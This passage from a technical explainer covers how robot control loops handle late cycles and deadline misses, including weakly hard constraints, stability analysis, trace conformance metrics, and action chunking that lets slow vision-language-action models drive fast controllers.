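A robot arm at rest with its brakes on stays where it is whatever command arrives. The original proof does not cover the late cycle, but it can be extended to do so by adding that the brakes ensure $x_{k+1} = x_k$. This extension does not work for a balancing robot that stands still only while its commands keep arriving.

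When a command is late, the motors' behaviour depends on the design. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) describes two options, holding the previous value or going to zero. If the motors hold the previous value and the late command equals it, the robot moves exactly as it would have if the command had arrived on time. A proof that requires on-time arrival still stops applying at that cycle, but one that only requires the motors to apply the right torque during the cycle still applies, so it is better to write the proof with the torque requirement. If the motors go to zero, neither proof covers the cycle.

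How the system handles the unfinished computation also matters. Under the Kill strategy, it terminates the computation at the deadline and starts the next cycle normally. Under Skip-Next, it lets the computation continue into the following period and starts the next computation one period later than planned, so the held command has to remain suitable for longer.

**The robot is measured back inside the verified region.** Suppose the unstable machine has a gain of 20 and a period of 20 ms, and its motor goes to zero if a command is missing. The verified set $S$ contains all errors up to 1, and the actuators can correct errors below 2. The error is 0.95 when one command fails to arrive:

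| Start of cycle | Error | In $S$? | Command in this cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ | 0.95 | Yes | Missing |
| $k+1$ | 1.16 | No | On time, at full strength |
| $k+2$ | 0.97 | Yes | On time |
| $k+3$ | 0.76 | Yes | On time |

The proof covers the run up to the start of cycle $k$ and again from the start of cycle $k+2$. The guarantee can restart there because the induction can begin from any state in $S$, not just the state at power-on. For the 40 ms between those two points, the engineer has only the recorded data.

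A restart is valid only if the measurement covers the whole state, including speeds and anything stored in the controller, such as the hidden state of a recurrent network. The measurement must also allow for sensor error. If readings can be wrong by 0.02, only a reading of 0.98 or less guarantees that the true error is within 1. The cycles after the restart must also be on time, which they may not be if the late computation has left a backlog.

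**Small timing errors add up even when every cycle is on time.** Suppose a robot's clock runs 50 parts per million slower than the clock of the conveyor beside it. Each 1 ms cycle is then off by 0.05 µs, which any reasonable check would accept. After eight hours the robot is 1.44 s behind, and a conveyor moving at 0.1 m/s has carried the part 14 cm past the position the robot calculates. An engineer who included the clock difference in the state would find the problem with a proof by induction. Every cycle increases the difference, so the second premise would fail at the edge of $S$.

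Segments of a trace can also be possible individually but impossible together. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum at rest. An unknown disturbance moves it to an angle of either $+a$ or $-a$, and the second reading is the same as the first. Both values are possible at each reading, so a log of $+a$ followed by $-a$ passes if each reading is checked separately, even though the model can never produce that sequence.

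A model is reachset-conformant if it can reach every value the real system can produce at each step, and trace-conformant if it can reproduce every whole sequence of outputs. Reachset conformance is enough to transfer a proof that an arm never enters a forbidden zone from the model to the real system. A requirement that connects different moments, such as "whenever the part slips, the grip tightens afterwards", generally needs trace conformance, so Muzy is right to check the joined trace as well as its segments.

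### Invalid evidence, an unsafe run or a refuted design

A late cycle most easily invalidates the trace as evidence that properties proved for the model also hold for the robot, because it breaks one of the conditions under which Muzy transfers them. Most of these properties may still hold for the robot, but the late cycle disproves one of them, the absence of deadline misses.

An engineer cannot tell from timestamps alone whether the run was unsafe. They have to check whether the arm left its permitted space, pressed too hard or reached a state it could not recover from.

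The engineer has to find the cause of the late cycle to decide whether it refutes the design. If the design gives a WCET of 0.8 ms and the program takes 1.1 ms, that single run refutes the figure. If the cycle was late because someone started a backup on the control computer against the operating instructions, the timing proof is still correct, but one of its assumptions was false. The design may still be poor if such mistakes are likely.

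Conner and colleagues note that a controller can sometimes satisfy its specification without reaching its goal, by preventing the environment from meeting an assumption. Similarly, a controller proved safe "if all commands are on time" would still satisfy that statement if its own slow computations kept making commands late. The designers therefore have to guarantee that the controller meets its deadlines rather than assume it.

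The strict rule for traces is also a choice, since Muzy's scheme lets the engineer set the criteria for comparing the robot with its model. He uses the pick-and-place robot to test the scheme under strict evaluation. In another of his examples, a digital replica tracks a spacecraft, and the difference between the two briefly jumps whenever the spacecraft enters or leaves an eclipse. If these jumps do not endanger the mission, he would allow larger differences at those times than during the rest of the orbit.

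After a failed comparison, the engineer may revise these criteria as well as the constraints. That is sensible if the old deadline was simply the sampling period, but it also lets the engineer loosen the criteria until the log passes. A new limit is more convincing if the engineer derives it from the machine itself and the robot then meets it in a new run.

### Eight hours at 1 kHz

If each of the 28.8 million cycles in an eight-hour shift at 1 kHz has the same probability $p$ of being late, independently of the others, the probability of at least one late cycle in the shift is

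$$1-(1-p)^{28{,}800{,}000}$$

| Probability that a cycle is late | Average number of late cycles per shift | Shifts with at least one late cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.029 | 2.8% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.29 | 25% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.9 | 94% |
| 1 in a million | 29 | Practically all |

For 99% of shifts to have no late cycles, at most about one cycle in 2.9 billion can be late. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take 8.6 billion cycles with none late, or about 99 days of continuous operation.

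The result also depends on where a trace starts and ends. Suppose the robot picks up and places a part every four seconds, or 7,200 parts in a shift. If one cycle in a million is late, practically every shift is invalid as a single trace. If each part has its own trace, only about 29 traces per shift, or 0.4%, are invalid. Shorter traces are reasonable if the engineer checks that the robot is in $S$ at the start of each one, because the proof can then restart there. Errors that build up over a shift still require a check of the whole shift.

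The share of invalid shifts is even more misleading when late cycles come in bursts. At an average rate of one late cycle in 100 million, 25% of shifts are invalid if the late cycles are isolated, but only about 3% if they come in bursts of ten. The robot with bursts therefore does better under the strict rule, although ten missing commands in a row are usually harder on a machine than ten separate ones. Rules that limit how many cycles may be late within a window take this into account.

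### Measuring how far a trace is off

Temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about time, offers measures less strict than a yes or no. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), one of them, spatial robustness, measures how far a value is from violating its limit. If a requirement must always hold, its overall score is the score at its worst moment.

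If each command is scored by the time left before its deadline, a command that arrives 0.2 ms late scores −0.2 ms. A shift also scores −0.2 ms, whether only one command is that late or all of them are. The score measures how late the worst command is, but not how often commands are late.

*Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes temporal robustness as the furthest that events can shift into the past or future without violating the requirement. Suppose a part is within reach from 200 to 260 ms and the gripper closes at 220 ms. The gripper could close up to 20 ms earlier or 40 ms later, so a 1 ms delay would hardly matter. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) keeps separate values for the two directions, which is useful here because a late command reduces only the 40 ms margin.

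*Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) also distinguishes between shifting all signals together in time and shifting each one separately. In its example, the requirement still holds when all signals shift together by up to 12 time steps, but only up to 3 when they shift separately. A late command delays the arm but not the conveyor, so the smaller number applies. Neither number proves that the robot can tolerate such a delay, because both describe shifted copies of a recorded signal, and in a feedback loop a late command also changes the motion that follows.

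Other measures compare the robot's trace with the trace of its model. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) requires that, for every moment in one trace, the other trace comes within $\varepsilon$ of the same value no more than $\tau$ earlier or later. With $\tau$ = 0.5 ms, a command that is 0.2 ms late would pass. Two commands in the wrong order might also pass if they are close enough together, which is a problem for the pick-and-place robot because its commands have to come in a fixed order.

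Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, use a stricter measure, the Skorokhod metric, which lets one trace run slightly faster or slower than the other but preserves the order of events. They prove that traces close under this metric satisfy similar, but not identical, properties.

For example, suppose the robot's timing differs from the model's by at most 0.2 ms and its position by at most 1 mm. In the model, the arm stops within 10 ms of a signal and stays at least 20 mm from a wall. Both the signal and the stop can shift by 0.2 ms, so the real arm is guaranteed to stop only within 10.4 ms. Its position can differ by 1 mm, so it is guaranteed to stay only 19 mm from the wall. An engineer who needs 10 ms on the real robot has to prove 9.6 ms on the model. Likewise, a proof that every command in the model follows its reading within 1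 ms guarantees only 1.4 ms on the robot, which is not enough for a hard deadline of 1 ms. Tests give only a lower bound on the difference between the robot and the model, because an untested input may produce a larger one.

*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) compares systems by whether they fulfil a particular task, so two robots can count as equivalent even if they move very differently. That may be enough if all that matters is whether a part reaches the bin, but it does not show that both robots meet the same requirement on force or distance.

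Lützow and colleagues change the model instead of relaxing the comparison. They add uncertainty until the model can reproduce all the measured traces, while keeping the range of possible behaviour as small as they can. They also bound the probability that a new run falls outside the model. If the measured traces include late cycles, the enlarged model has to cover their effects, and the engineer can try to prove the safety properties again. The guarantee for new runs is only probabilistic, and the proof may fail, for example if the enlarged model allows the arm to swing 5 mm further and the wall is 4 mm beyond the arm's previous limit.

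## When late cycles can be tolerated

Many control loops still work when some cycles are late, which is the main objection to invalidating a trace for one late cycle. A loop keeps correcting its errors, so the next command can often make up for a missing one. An engineer who knows which patterns of late cycles a loop tolerates can replace "no cycle is late" with a looser rule.

### What engineers say they accept

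Between December 2019 and April 2020, 120 people who develop real-time embedded systems in industry answered a survey, each about one system they knew well. When asked how often the most time-critical functions could miss a deadline without causing a system failure, 15% of the 101 who answered said never, 45% said some misses were acceptable and 35% did not know. One in five could accept more than one miss in 100. In reply to another question, only 7% said that misses never happen in their system.

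The survey's organisers recruited through their own contacts and those of fellow academics, so the answers represent companies with links to real-time research, not the whole industry. The answers are also more than six years old. Most importantly, they record what engineers believe their systems can survive, not what anyone measured. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems* (Vreman, Cervin and Maggio, 2021) cites the survey as evidence that real systems suffer blackouts of more than ten cycles, but respondents were asked how long a blackout their system could tolerate.

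*A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems* (Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer, 2026) cites surveys of practitioners as confirmation that deadline misses are unavoidable. The 35% who did not know are therefore the most worrying group, because they cannot tell a harmless miss from a dangerous one.

### Limits on late cycles within a window

A weakly hard constraint limits how many cycles may be late within any window of consecutive cycles. Guillem Bernat, Alan Burns and Albert Llamosí introduced the idea in 2001, in four forms. In any window of $k$ consecutive cycles:

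- at most $m$ are late;
- at least $h$ are on time;
- at most $m$ in a row are late;
- at least $h$ in a row are on time.

The first two rules are equivalent when $m + h = k$. The Franka arm's limit of about 20 lost packets in a row is an example of the third.

The window slides along the trace one cycle at a time. Suppose at most one cycle in any five may be late, and cycles 3 and 7 are late. A program that checked cycles 1 to 5 and then 6 to 10 would find one late cycle in each block and pass the trace. But the window from cycle 3 to cycle 7 contains both late cycles, so the trace breaks the rule. In Muzy's scheme, such a constraint belongs to the check on the joined trace, since no single cycle can satisfy or violate it.

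The shorthand $(m,k)$ is easy to misread because papers define $m$ in two ways. In the older $(m,k)$-firm rule, which Moncef Hamdaoui and Parameswaran Ramanathan proposed in 1995, at least $m$ cycles out of $k$ must be on time. *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (Gaukler, Rheinfels and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition, but in many later papers $m$ is the number of permitted misses. *REPOSE* contains both definitions. A constraint of (2, 20) allows 18 late cycles under the first definition and two under the second.

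### What to do with a late computation

After an overrun, the choice between Kill and Skip-Next affects the age of the reading used to compute the next command. Suppose a controller has a 10 ms period, commands take effect at the end of a period, and a computation that starts at time zero takes 12 ms.

Under Kill, the system discards the computation at 10 ms and starts again with a new reading. If the second attempt takes 8 ms, its command takes effect at 20 ms and uses a reading that is 10 ms old. Under Skip-Next, the first computation finishes at 12 ms, and its command also takes effect at 20 ms but uses a reading that is 20 ms old. Kill therefore uses a newer reading after an isolated overrun. But if every computation takes 12 ms, Kill never produces a command, while Skip-Next produces one every 20 ms.

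A third option, Queue, starts the next computation as soon as the late one finishes, at 12 ms in this example. Vreman and colleagues reject it because one overrun can cause a series of others. Seidel and colleagues mention newer experiments in which it helped, but also leave it out because the many possible outcomes after an overrun make it hard to guarantee anything.

Most methods for designing controllers with guarantees under weakly hard constraints assume Kill. A killed computation has the same effect on the machine as a lost network packet, which control theorists had already studied. Seidel and colleagues object that common operating systems do not kill late computations by default. The programmer has to add checks that interrupt the computation, and these use up time when little is left. A typical control program finishes its computation, checks the clock and waits for the next regular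 start, which amounts to Skip-Next, so a proof that assumes Kill does not cover a robot running it.

### What the motors do in the meantime

Until a new command arrives, the motors can keep applying the last one or switch to a zero command. Vreman and colleagues suggest that keeping the last command makes sense when the machine needs a steady push to stay in place, and that a zero command may be safer for an unstable machine. They add that neither option is better in general.

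The unstable machine from the discussion of delay confirms this. Its error grows at a rate of 10 per second, and the period is 20 ms. The table gives the largest number of late cycles that can follow each on-time one without making the loop unstable, if the actuators' limits are ignored.

| Controller gain | Motor holds the last command | Motor goes to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 40 | 1 | 5 |

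With a gain of 20, an on-time command removes 22% of the error in one cycle. Holding that command through late cycles removes the rest, and the machine doesn't go too far past its target until the fifth late cycle. If the motor output goes to zero instead, the error grows by 22% in each late cycle, so two late cycles more than undo the correction. With a gain of 40, one on-time cycle removes two thirds of the error. Holding this stronger command soon overshoots the target, but if the output goes to zero, the small remaining error takes several cycles to grow back.

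The best choice therefore depends on both the controller and the machine, and an engineer who retunes the gain has to reconsider it. Vreman and colleagues compared the options on 133 models of industrial processes and found that the choice between holding the last command and setting it to zero affected performance much more than the choice between Kill and Skip-Next.

### Testing stability

For a linear machine and controller, each cycle multiplies the state by a matrix, one for an on-time cycle and another for a late one. Skip-Next needs a third for the cycle in which a late computation finishes. A run is the product of these matrices in the order the cycles occurred, and the loop is stable if every permitted product shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

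If the same pattern repeats for ever, the engineer multiplies the matrices for one repetition and checks that the result shrinks the state in the long run. If the order can vary, the usual tool is the joint spectral radius, the fastest average growth per cycle that any sequence can achieve:

$$\rho = \lim_{N\to\infty}\;\max_{\text{sequences of length } N}\;\left\|A_N\cdots A_2A_1\right\|^{1/N}$$

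$A_i$ is the matrix of cycle $i$. For each length $N$, the formula takes the most that any sequence of $N$ cycles can magnify the state and expresses it as an average factor per cycle. If $\rho$ is below 1, the state decays to zero under every sequence.

Suppose the state is a single number that halves in an on-time cycle and grows by 10% in a late one. If any sequence is allowed, the worst has only late cycles, so $\rho$ is 1.1 and the loop is unstable. A limit on consecutive late cycles changes the result. The engineer can combine each run of late cycles with the on-time cycle that ends it and treat the group as one step. With $n$ late cycles, the group multiplies the state by

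$$1.1^n \times 0.5$$

which is 0.97 for $n = 7$ and 1.07 for $n = 8$. The loop is therefore stable with up to seven late cycles before each on-time one. Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020), in *Control-System Stability*, use the joint spectral radius in this way for limits on consecutive late cycles, and apply it to an industrial case.

With matrices, the calculation is much harder because the order of multiplication matters. *SparseJSR* (Wang, Maggio and Magron, 2020) cites a proof that no algorithm can always decide whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1, even for two matrices. Programs therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. An upper bound below 1 proves stability, and a lower bound above 1 proves instability. If 1 lies between them, the bounds don't show whether the system is stable.

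*Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* analyzes a simulated industrial process with a period of 0.5 s and a standard controller. It covers one late cycle in windows of two to six cycles and two late cycles in windows of three to six. Its table lists the shortest window for which the paper proves stability.

| Late computation | Motor command | One late cycle | Two late cycles |
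|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | Zero | any 3 | not proved |
| Kill | Hold | any 3 | any 6 |
| Skip-Next | Zero | any 2 | any 5 |
| Skip-Next | Hold | any 2 | any 6 |

All the lower bounds were below 1, so the calculation did not show that any of the patterns was unstable. The process would settle even without a controller. The missing stability proofs may therefore reflect a limitation of the method rather than instability in the loop.

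The paper also proves that a loop that is stable under one limit on late cycles is stable under any stricter limit. For example, a loop that is stable with at most one late cycle in any three is also stable with at most one in any ten, because every trace that satisfies the second limit satisfies the first. The people who schedule the software can therefore tighten the limit without asking the control engineers to repeat their analysis.

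### Stable loops that leave the safe region

The loop in the example remains stable with up to seven late cycles in a row, but the state nearly doubles before the on-time cycle brings it back, since $1.1^7 = 1.95$. If the robot hits something once the state exceeds 1.5 times its starting value, only four late cycles in a row are safe, because $1.1^4 = 1.46$ and $1.1^5 = 1.61$.

The share of late cycles is also not enough to determine whether they can be tolerated. The rules "at most four late in any five" and "at most eight late in any ten" both allow 80% of cycles to be late, and the loop is stable under both. But the second rule allows eight late cycles in a row, which would take the state to 2.14.

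Disturbances lower the limit further. Gaukler and colleagues replace the whole state with one number $v$ that is never smaller than the true error:

$$v_{i+1} = \rho_i v_i + \beta |w_i|$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the growth factor for cycle $i$, which depends on whether the cycle is late, $w_i$ is the disturbance, and $\beta$ is a constant of the loop, equal to 1 in the example. If the robot can be pushed by up to 0.1 in every cycle, two late cycles can take the state from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.42, and a third would take it to 1.66.

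| Requirement | Late cycles allowed before each on-time one | Highest state |
|---|---|---|
| The state shrinks in the long run | 7 | 1.95 |
| The state stays below 1.5 | 4 | 1.46 |
| The state stays below 1.5 despite a push of up to 0.1 per cycle | 2 | 1.42 |

A robot can update $v$ while it runs, which helps when overloads are rare. Gaukler and colleagues describe a loop that normally loses one command in ten and occasionally four in ten. A fixed analysis has to assume a constant loss of four in ten, which would make the loop unstable. The running bound rises during the overload and falls afterwards, so it can show that this particular run stayed within its limit.

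Some safety analyses instead bound the distance between the robot's actual path and the path it would have followed with every cycle on time. In the example without pushes, two late cycles leave the state at 1.21 instead of 0.25, a deviation of 0.96, and a third late cycle raises the deviation to 1.21. If the robot has one unit of clearance around its planned path, it can tolerate two late cycles but not three. Such a bound can also distinguish Kill from Skip-Next, or hold from zero, when all the combinations are stable.

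### Bursts of late cycles on a pendulum

Vreman and colleagues studied bursts of late cycles, which can occur after a hardware reset or a lost connection, for example. They added a fifth constraint because none of the original four specifies how many on-time cycles must follow a burst. Under the fifth, a burst of at most $m$ late cycles must be followed by a minimum number of on-time ones.

The main test was a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a rotating arm. The controller, a linear-quadratic regulator with a period of 10 ms, turns the arm to keep the rod upright. It balances the size of the error against the effort of correcting it. In the published model, the tilt of a freely falling rod grows by about 5.8% per cycle, doubling roughly every 12 cycles.

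The stability map covers bursts of up to 50 late cycles followed by up to 25 on-time ones. Kill seemed to tolerate more patterns than Skip-Next throughout, and neither hold nor zero was always better. When the same burst and recovery repeated exactly, the map had unexpected peaks in tolerance. With Kill and hold, for instance, the loop tolerated longer bursts with five on-time cycles between them than with four or six. These peaks come from the system's natural oscillation, and most of the extra tolerance disappears if burst length can vary. An engineer who tests only one regular pattern of late cycles could land on such a peak and overestimate how much lateness the loop can tolerate.

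The maps are also limited by the linear model, in which enough on-time cycles can undo a repeated burst of late cycles of any length. Fifty late cycles without a command would magnify a falling rod's tilt about 17 times, from 2° to 33°. The controller's calculations hold only near the upright position, so it might not be able to recover a real rod from that angle.

For this reason, Vreman and colleagues also calculated a cost that combines error and control effort, and recorded how high it rose after a burst and how many on-time cycles it needed to return close to normal. They compared the simulation with a real pendulum and found the simulation accurate enough to draw conclusions about performance, despite noise and effects that the linear model omits.

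### Putting the tolerance to use

If engineers know in advance which patterns of late cycles to expect, they can design the controller for them. Seidel and colleagues give a method for linear systems under Kill and Skip-Next. It guarantees stability and limits the effect of disturbances on the outputs for every permitted pattern. The controller's gains can either stay fixed or change according to which recent cycles were late. On a Furuta pendulum, controllers designed this way had significantly better stability and performance than conventional ones.

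In *Deadline-Miss-Adaptive Controller Implementation for Real-Time Control Systems*, Vreman, Mandrioli and Cervin (2022) adapt an existing controller instead. After a run of late cycles, the system adjusts the controller's parameters to make up for the missed updates. Engineers can compute the adjustments beforehand without a model of the machine. In tests on one real and many simulated machines, this improved performance and robustness.

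Tolerating late cycles also frees processor time. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance*, give an example with four programs on one processor. One, a controller, runs twice per cycle and compares the results to detect errors caused by radiation or faulty hardware. After an error it has to run a third time, which makes it miss its deadline. The designer would have to give up this protection under a hard deadline, but can keep it if the loop tolerates two late cycles in any ten.

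*REPOSE* makes a similar case for security. When a monitor suspects an attack, the system clears the affected program's memory or restarts it, and either can make a cycle late. In 5,000 artificial sets of ten programs, with the processor 80% busy, these responses reduced feasibility by 0.06% under weakly hard constraints and by 29% under hard ones. The experiment assumed how many late cycles each program could tolerate, so a real machine benefits only if it can tolerate that many.

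### The strict side's reply

A tolerated pattern of late cycles is still a bound that someone has to prove. If engineers have proved a loop safe for at most one late cycle in any 100 consecutive cycles, the proof no longer applies when two of those 100 are late, just as a proof that requires every command on time no longer applies after one late cycle.

The looser rule also needs two proofs. One shows that the machine survives the permitted patterns of late cycles, and the other shows that the software never produces any other patterns. The second proof can contain unexpected errors. For example, *Exploring Busy Period for Worst-Case Deadline Failure Probability Analysis* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an error in earlier methods for calculating the probability of a missed deadline.

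In their example, an urgent program runs at most once every 6 ms and takes either 2 or 5 ms, with equal probability. A less urgent program takes 3 ms and has to finish within 5 ms of its start signal. As with the CAN bus, the older methods used a rule that was correct for another kind of analysis but not for this one. They assumed that the worst case occurs when both programs become ready at once, which gives a 50% probability of a missed deadline. But if the less urgent program becomes ready 4 ms after the urgent one, two runs of the urgent program can delay it. It finishes in time only if both runs are short, so the probability of a miss is 75%.

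Testing supports a weakly hard constraint much better than a hard one, provided that late cycles are independent. Hartmann and colleagues' million runs of the network for the levitating carrier could not rule out up to 43 late cycles an hour. At that rate, two independent late cycles would fall within 100 cycles of each other only about once in 78 hours. But if one late cycle in a hundred also makes the next one late, this happens about once every 2.3 hours. The tests would therefore have to establish how late cycles cluster, which a test without any late cycles cannot do.

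### Proofs for learned controllers

The stability proofs by Seidel and colleagues and Vreman and colleagues require a linear controller, and a neural network is nonlinear. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* lists a few methods for nonlinear systems, but most of them assume that a late computation is discarded. Ma and colleagues' proof for a neural network with irregular readings is close to what is needed but does not cover overruns.

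Gaukler and colleagues offer the most promising route because their bound does not depend on the form of the controller. It requires only a proof that the loop settles at a known rate when every cycle is on time, and a limit on how much one cycle can magnify the difference between two states. They describe their argument for nonlinear systems as a sketch. An engineer would also have to establish both conditions for the network, and mathematical upper bounds on a network's slope are usually too high.

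Even for a linear loop, the bound can be very pessimistic. In the example above, a late cycle leaves the state higher than an on-time cycle would by 0.6 times its old value, so with $\beta = 1$ the bound grows by a factor of $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$, which matches the state's true growth. If the state instead has several components and can double before it starts to halve in each cycle, $\beta$ has to be at least 2, and the factor for a late cycle becomes $0.5 + 2 \times 0.6 = 1.7$. The bound then guarantees stability with only one late cycle before each on-time one, even if the loop could stay stable with seven.

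A recurrent network adds a practical difficulty. Under Kill, the system must restore the network's memory to its state before the discarded computation. Otherwise, the next cycle starts from a half-updated memory, which no proof covers. Under Skip-Next, the memory stays intact but advances only one step while the machine moves through two or more periods. This mismatch never occurs in training if every training cycle finishes on time.

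## Slow learned policies inside fast control loops

A VLA model that needs 100 ms for one inference would miss every deadline in a 1 kHz joint loop, so a limit on late cycles cannot help. Robot builders instead keep the model out of that loop. The model produces a short stretch of motion in advance, and a fast conventional controller executes it while the model computes the next stretch.

### Action chunks

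An action chunk is a sequence of future actions that a policy produces in one inference. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports running a VLA model called π0.5 on a two-armed robot. The model produces 50 actions at a time, spaced 20 ms apart, so one chunk covers a second. Each action gives the arms a target position. A controller such as the spring-and-damper law can track these targets, and at 1 kHz it completes 20 cycles per action.

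The fast controller reads the current target from memory instead of waiting for the model, so engineers can bound its execution time and bus latency as they would for a robot without a neural network.

Making the model faster rarely helps enough. π0, an earlier model with 3 billion parameters, takes 46 ms on a good consumer graphics processor before it starts to compute any actions, which is more than twice the 20 ms between actions. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, took 321 ms even after other researchers had optimised it for speed.

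### Pausing or overlapping

In synchronous execution, the robot carries out part of a chunk, often 25 of 50 actions, and then stops while the model computes the next chunk. The pauses slow the robot down and make it move differently from the demonstrations it learned from. A position-controlled arm can hold still while it waits, but a robot that the policy controls through forces keeps moving under the last force it applied.

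In asynchronous execution, the model starts computing the next chunk of actions while the robot is still executing the old one. If inference takes $d$ action steps, the first $d$ actions of the new chunk are out of date when it arrives, and the robot skips them.

The target can jump when the controller switches between chunks, for example if the old chunk would take the hand over an obstacle and the new one would take it underneath. With a joint stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, a jump of 0.1 radians adds 10 newton-metres of torque from one 1 ms cycle to the next, even if no command is late. Averaging the two chunks reduces the jump but sends the hand towards the obstacle. When Black, Galliker and Levine added 100 ms of latency to a robot that averaged its chunks, it oscillated so strongly that it triggered its protective stop.

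### Real-time chunking

Their own method, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one:

1. A background program takes the latest observation and estimates how many steps $d$ the inference will need. It uses the longest of the recent delays.
2. It freezes the first $d$ actions at their old values, since the robot will carry these out whatever the model computes.
3. The model fills in the remaining actions so that they fit the frozen ones.
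4. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it arrives, skipping the actions whose time has passed.

The third step takes place while the model refines random numbers into actions, which took $n = 5$ steps on the real robot. If $A^\tau$ is the unfinished chunk, $o$ the observation and $v$ the change that the network proposes, one step is

$$A^{\tau+1/n} = A^{\tau} + \frac{1}{n}\Big(v(A^{\tau}, o, \tau) + g\Big)$$

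where $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. The extra term $g$ pulls the chunk towards the old one. The pull is strongest for the frozen actions, weakens for later ones and is zero where the old chunk has ended. Computing $g$ means working backwards through the network at every step, which raised the model's latency from 76 to 97 ms.

The estimate of $d$ is the maximum measured over a few inferences. If an inference takes longer than the estimate, the robot switches to the new chunk at an action that the method tied only loosely to the old chunk, and the target may jump. If it takes much longer, the robot runs out of actions.

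Black, Galliker and Levine tested real-time chunking on six tasks, including folding laundry and lighting a candle with a match, in 480 trials across all methods and delays. Adding 100 or 200 ms of latency did not reduce the robot's throughput with this method, whereas synchronous execution slowed steadily as latency increased. On the candle task, which unlike most of the others did not allow the robot to retry after a mistake, real-time chunking had a large advantage in success as well as speed.

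*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moves the correction from run time into training. The researchers picked a random delay for each training example, gave the model the correct actions for that delay and trained it to produce only the rest. On a robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, average latency including the network fell from 135 to 108 ms, with similar success and speed. But the training covered delays of at most 10 steps, or 200 ms at 50 Hz, so designers have to know the likely latency before they train.

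### Predicting the robot's state at the switch

A new chunk can join the previous one smoothly and still not suit the present situation. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) points out that neither version of real-time chunking explicitly compensates for the robot's movement during inference.

*VLASH* (2025) predicts the robot's future state by adding the already chosen actions that it will carry out in the meantime to its current state. If a joint is at 0.50 radians and the next ten actions each move it by 0.01, the model plans from 0.60. However, the model still receives the old camera image, in which the arm has not moved.

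*FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also predicts the image. It takes the features that the model extracts from the camera image, shifts them according to the robot's planned motion, and fills in whatever the arm has uncovered. This works best for changes that the robot itself causes. A part on a conveyor moving at 0.1 m/s travels 2 cm in 200 ms, and neither the robot's planned actions nor a single old image shows how fast the part is moving.

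*JEPA-Tuner* (Qu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains such a predictor together with the policy. The new chunk then starts at the moment of the switch, so the robot can execute it from the first action.

Another method, A2C2, keeps the old chunk, but at every step a small network adjusts the next action using the latest observation.

### How the methods compare

Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared four of these methods under the same conditions. One set of tests used ten simulated fast-motion tasks from the Kinetix suite. With 16-action chunks and a delay of 8 steps, A2C2 still solved more than 90% of them, compared with less than 40% for a robot that switched chunks without correction.

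The other tests used a small VLA model and 40 tasks for a simulated Franka arm, with 50-action chunks and ten trials per task and delay. The success rates are approximate:

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switching without correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking at inference time | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking in training, delays up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| *VLASH*, delays up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
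| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

Both versions of real-time chunking lose most of their benefit at long delays. This is plausible because they smooth the join between action chunks but still rely on an old observation. The *VLASH* result is an upper bound because, on these tasks, Agouzoul gave it the robot's true future state from recorded demonstrations, which a real robot would not have.

Delays of 20 steps can occur in practice. On an older graphics processor, the unmodified model took 405 ms per chunk, or 20 steps at 50 Hz. With real-time chunking at inference time, it took 470 ms, or 23 steps, which is longer than any delay in the comparison.

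The ranking may also change on real hardware. In *Acting While Understanding*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran A2C2 ten times on each of six tasks with two real arms, and it succeeded in only 40% of trials. Agouzoul's delays were also fixed, whereas real delays vary with the network and the processor's load.

### The buffer condition

Chunks replace the model's impossible 1 ms deadline with a longer one. An inference must finish before the robot runs out of actions. Let $H$ be the number of actions in a chunk, $s$ the number of steps between the starts of two inferences and $\Delta t$ the time per action. When an inference starts, $H - s$ actions remain, so its latency $L$ has to satisfy

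$$L \le (H-s)\,\Delta t$$

The latency includes the camera and the network as well as the model. It should be no longer than $s\,\Delta t$, or the model will still be running when the next inference is due.

If each chunk holds 50 actions, the robot runs at 50 Hz and a new inference starts every 25 steps, then 25 actions remain when an inference starts, enough for 500 ms. A 200 ms inference uses up 10 of them and leaves 15. The first 10 actions of the new chunk are out of date when it arrives, so the robot skips them and carries out the next 25 before it switches again.

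The run is therefore admissible if every joint cycle meets its 1 ms deadline and every inference meets the buffer condition. As with execution times, guaranteeing future runs requires an upper bound on $L$, not just a log.

Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Switch*, measured these quantities on a real arm. Longer chunks give the model more time, but the later actions in them are less accurate, especially where the robot changes from one part of a task to another, such as from reaching to grasping. Their method, RACE, predicts when these changes will occur and uses the prediction to generate the chunk. They tested it on a six-joint arm that put a bowl on a plate, with 30 actions per second, real-time chunking and 50 trials per version:

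| | Standard model, 10-action chunks | Standard model, 40-action chunks | RACE, 40-action chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean latency | 271 ms | 285 ms | 372 ms |
| Motion left in a chunk when it arrives | 234 ms | 1,160 ms | 1,072 ms |
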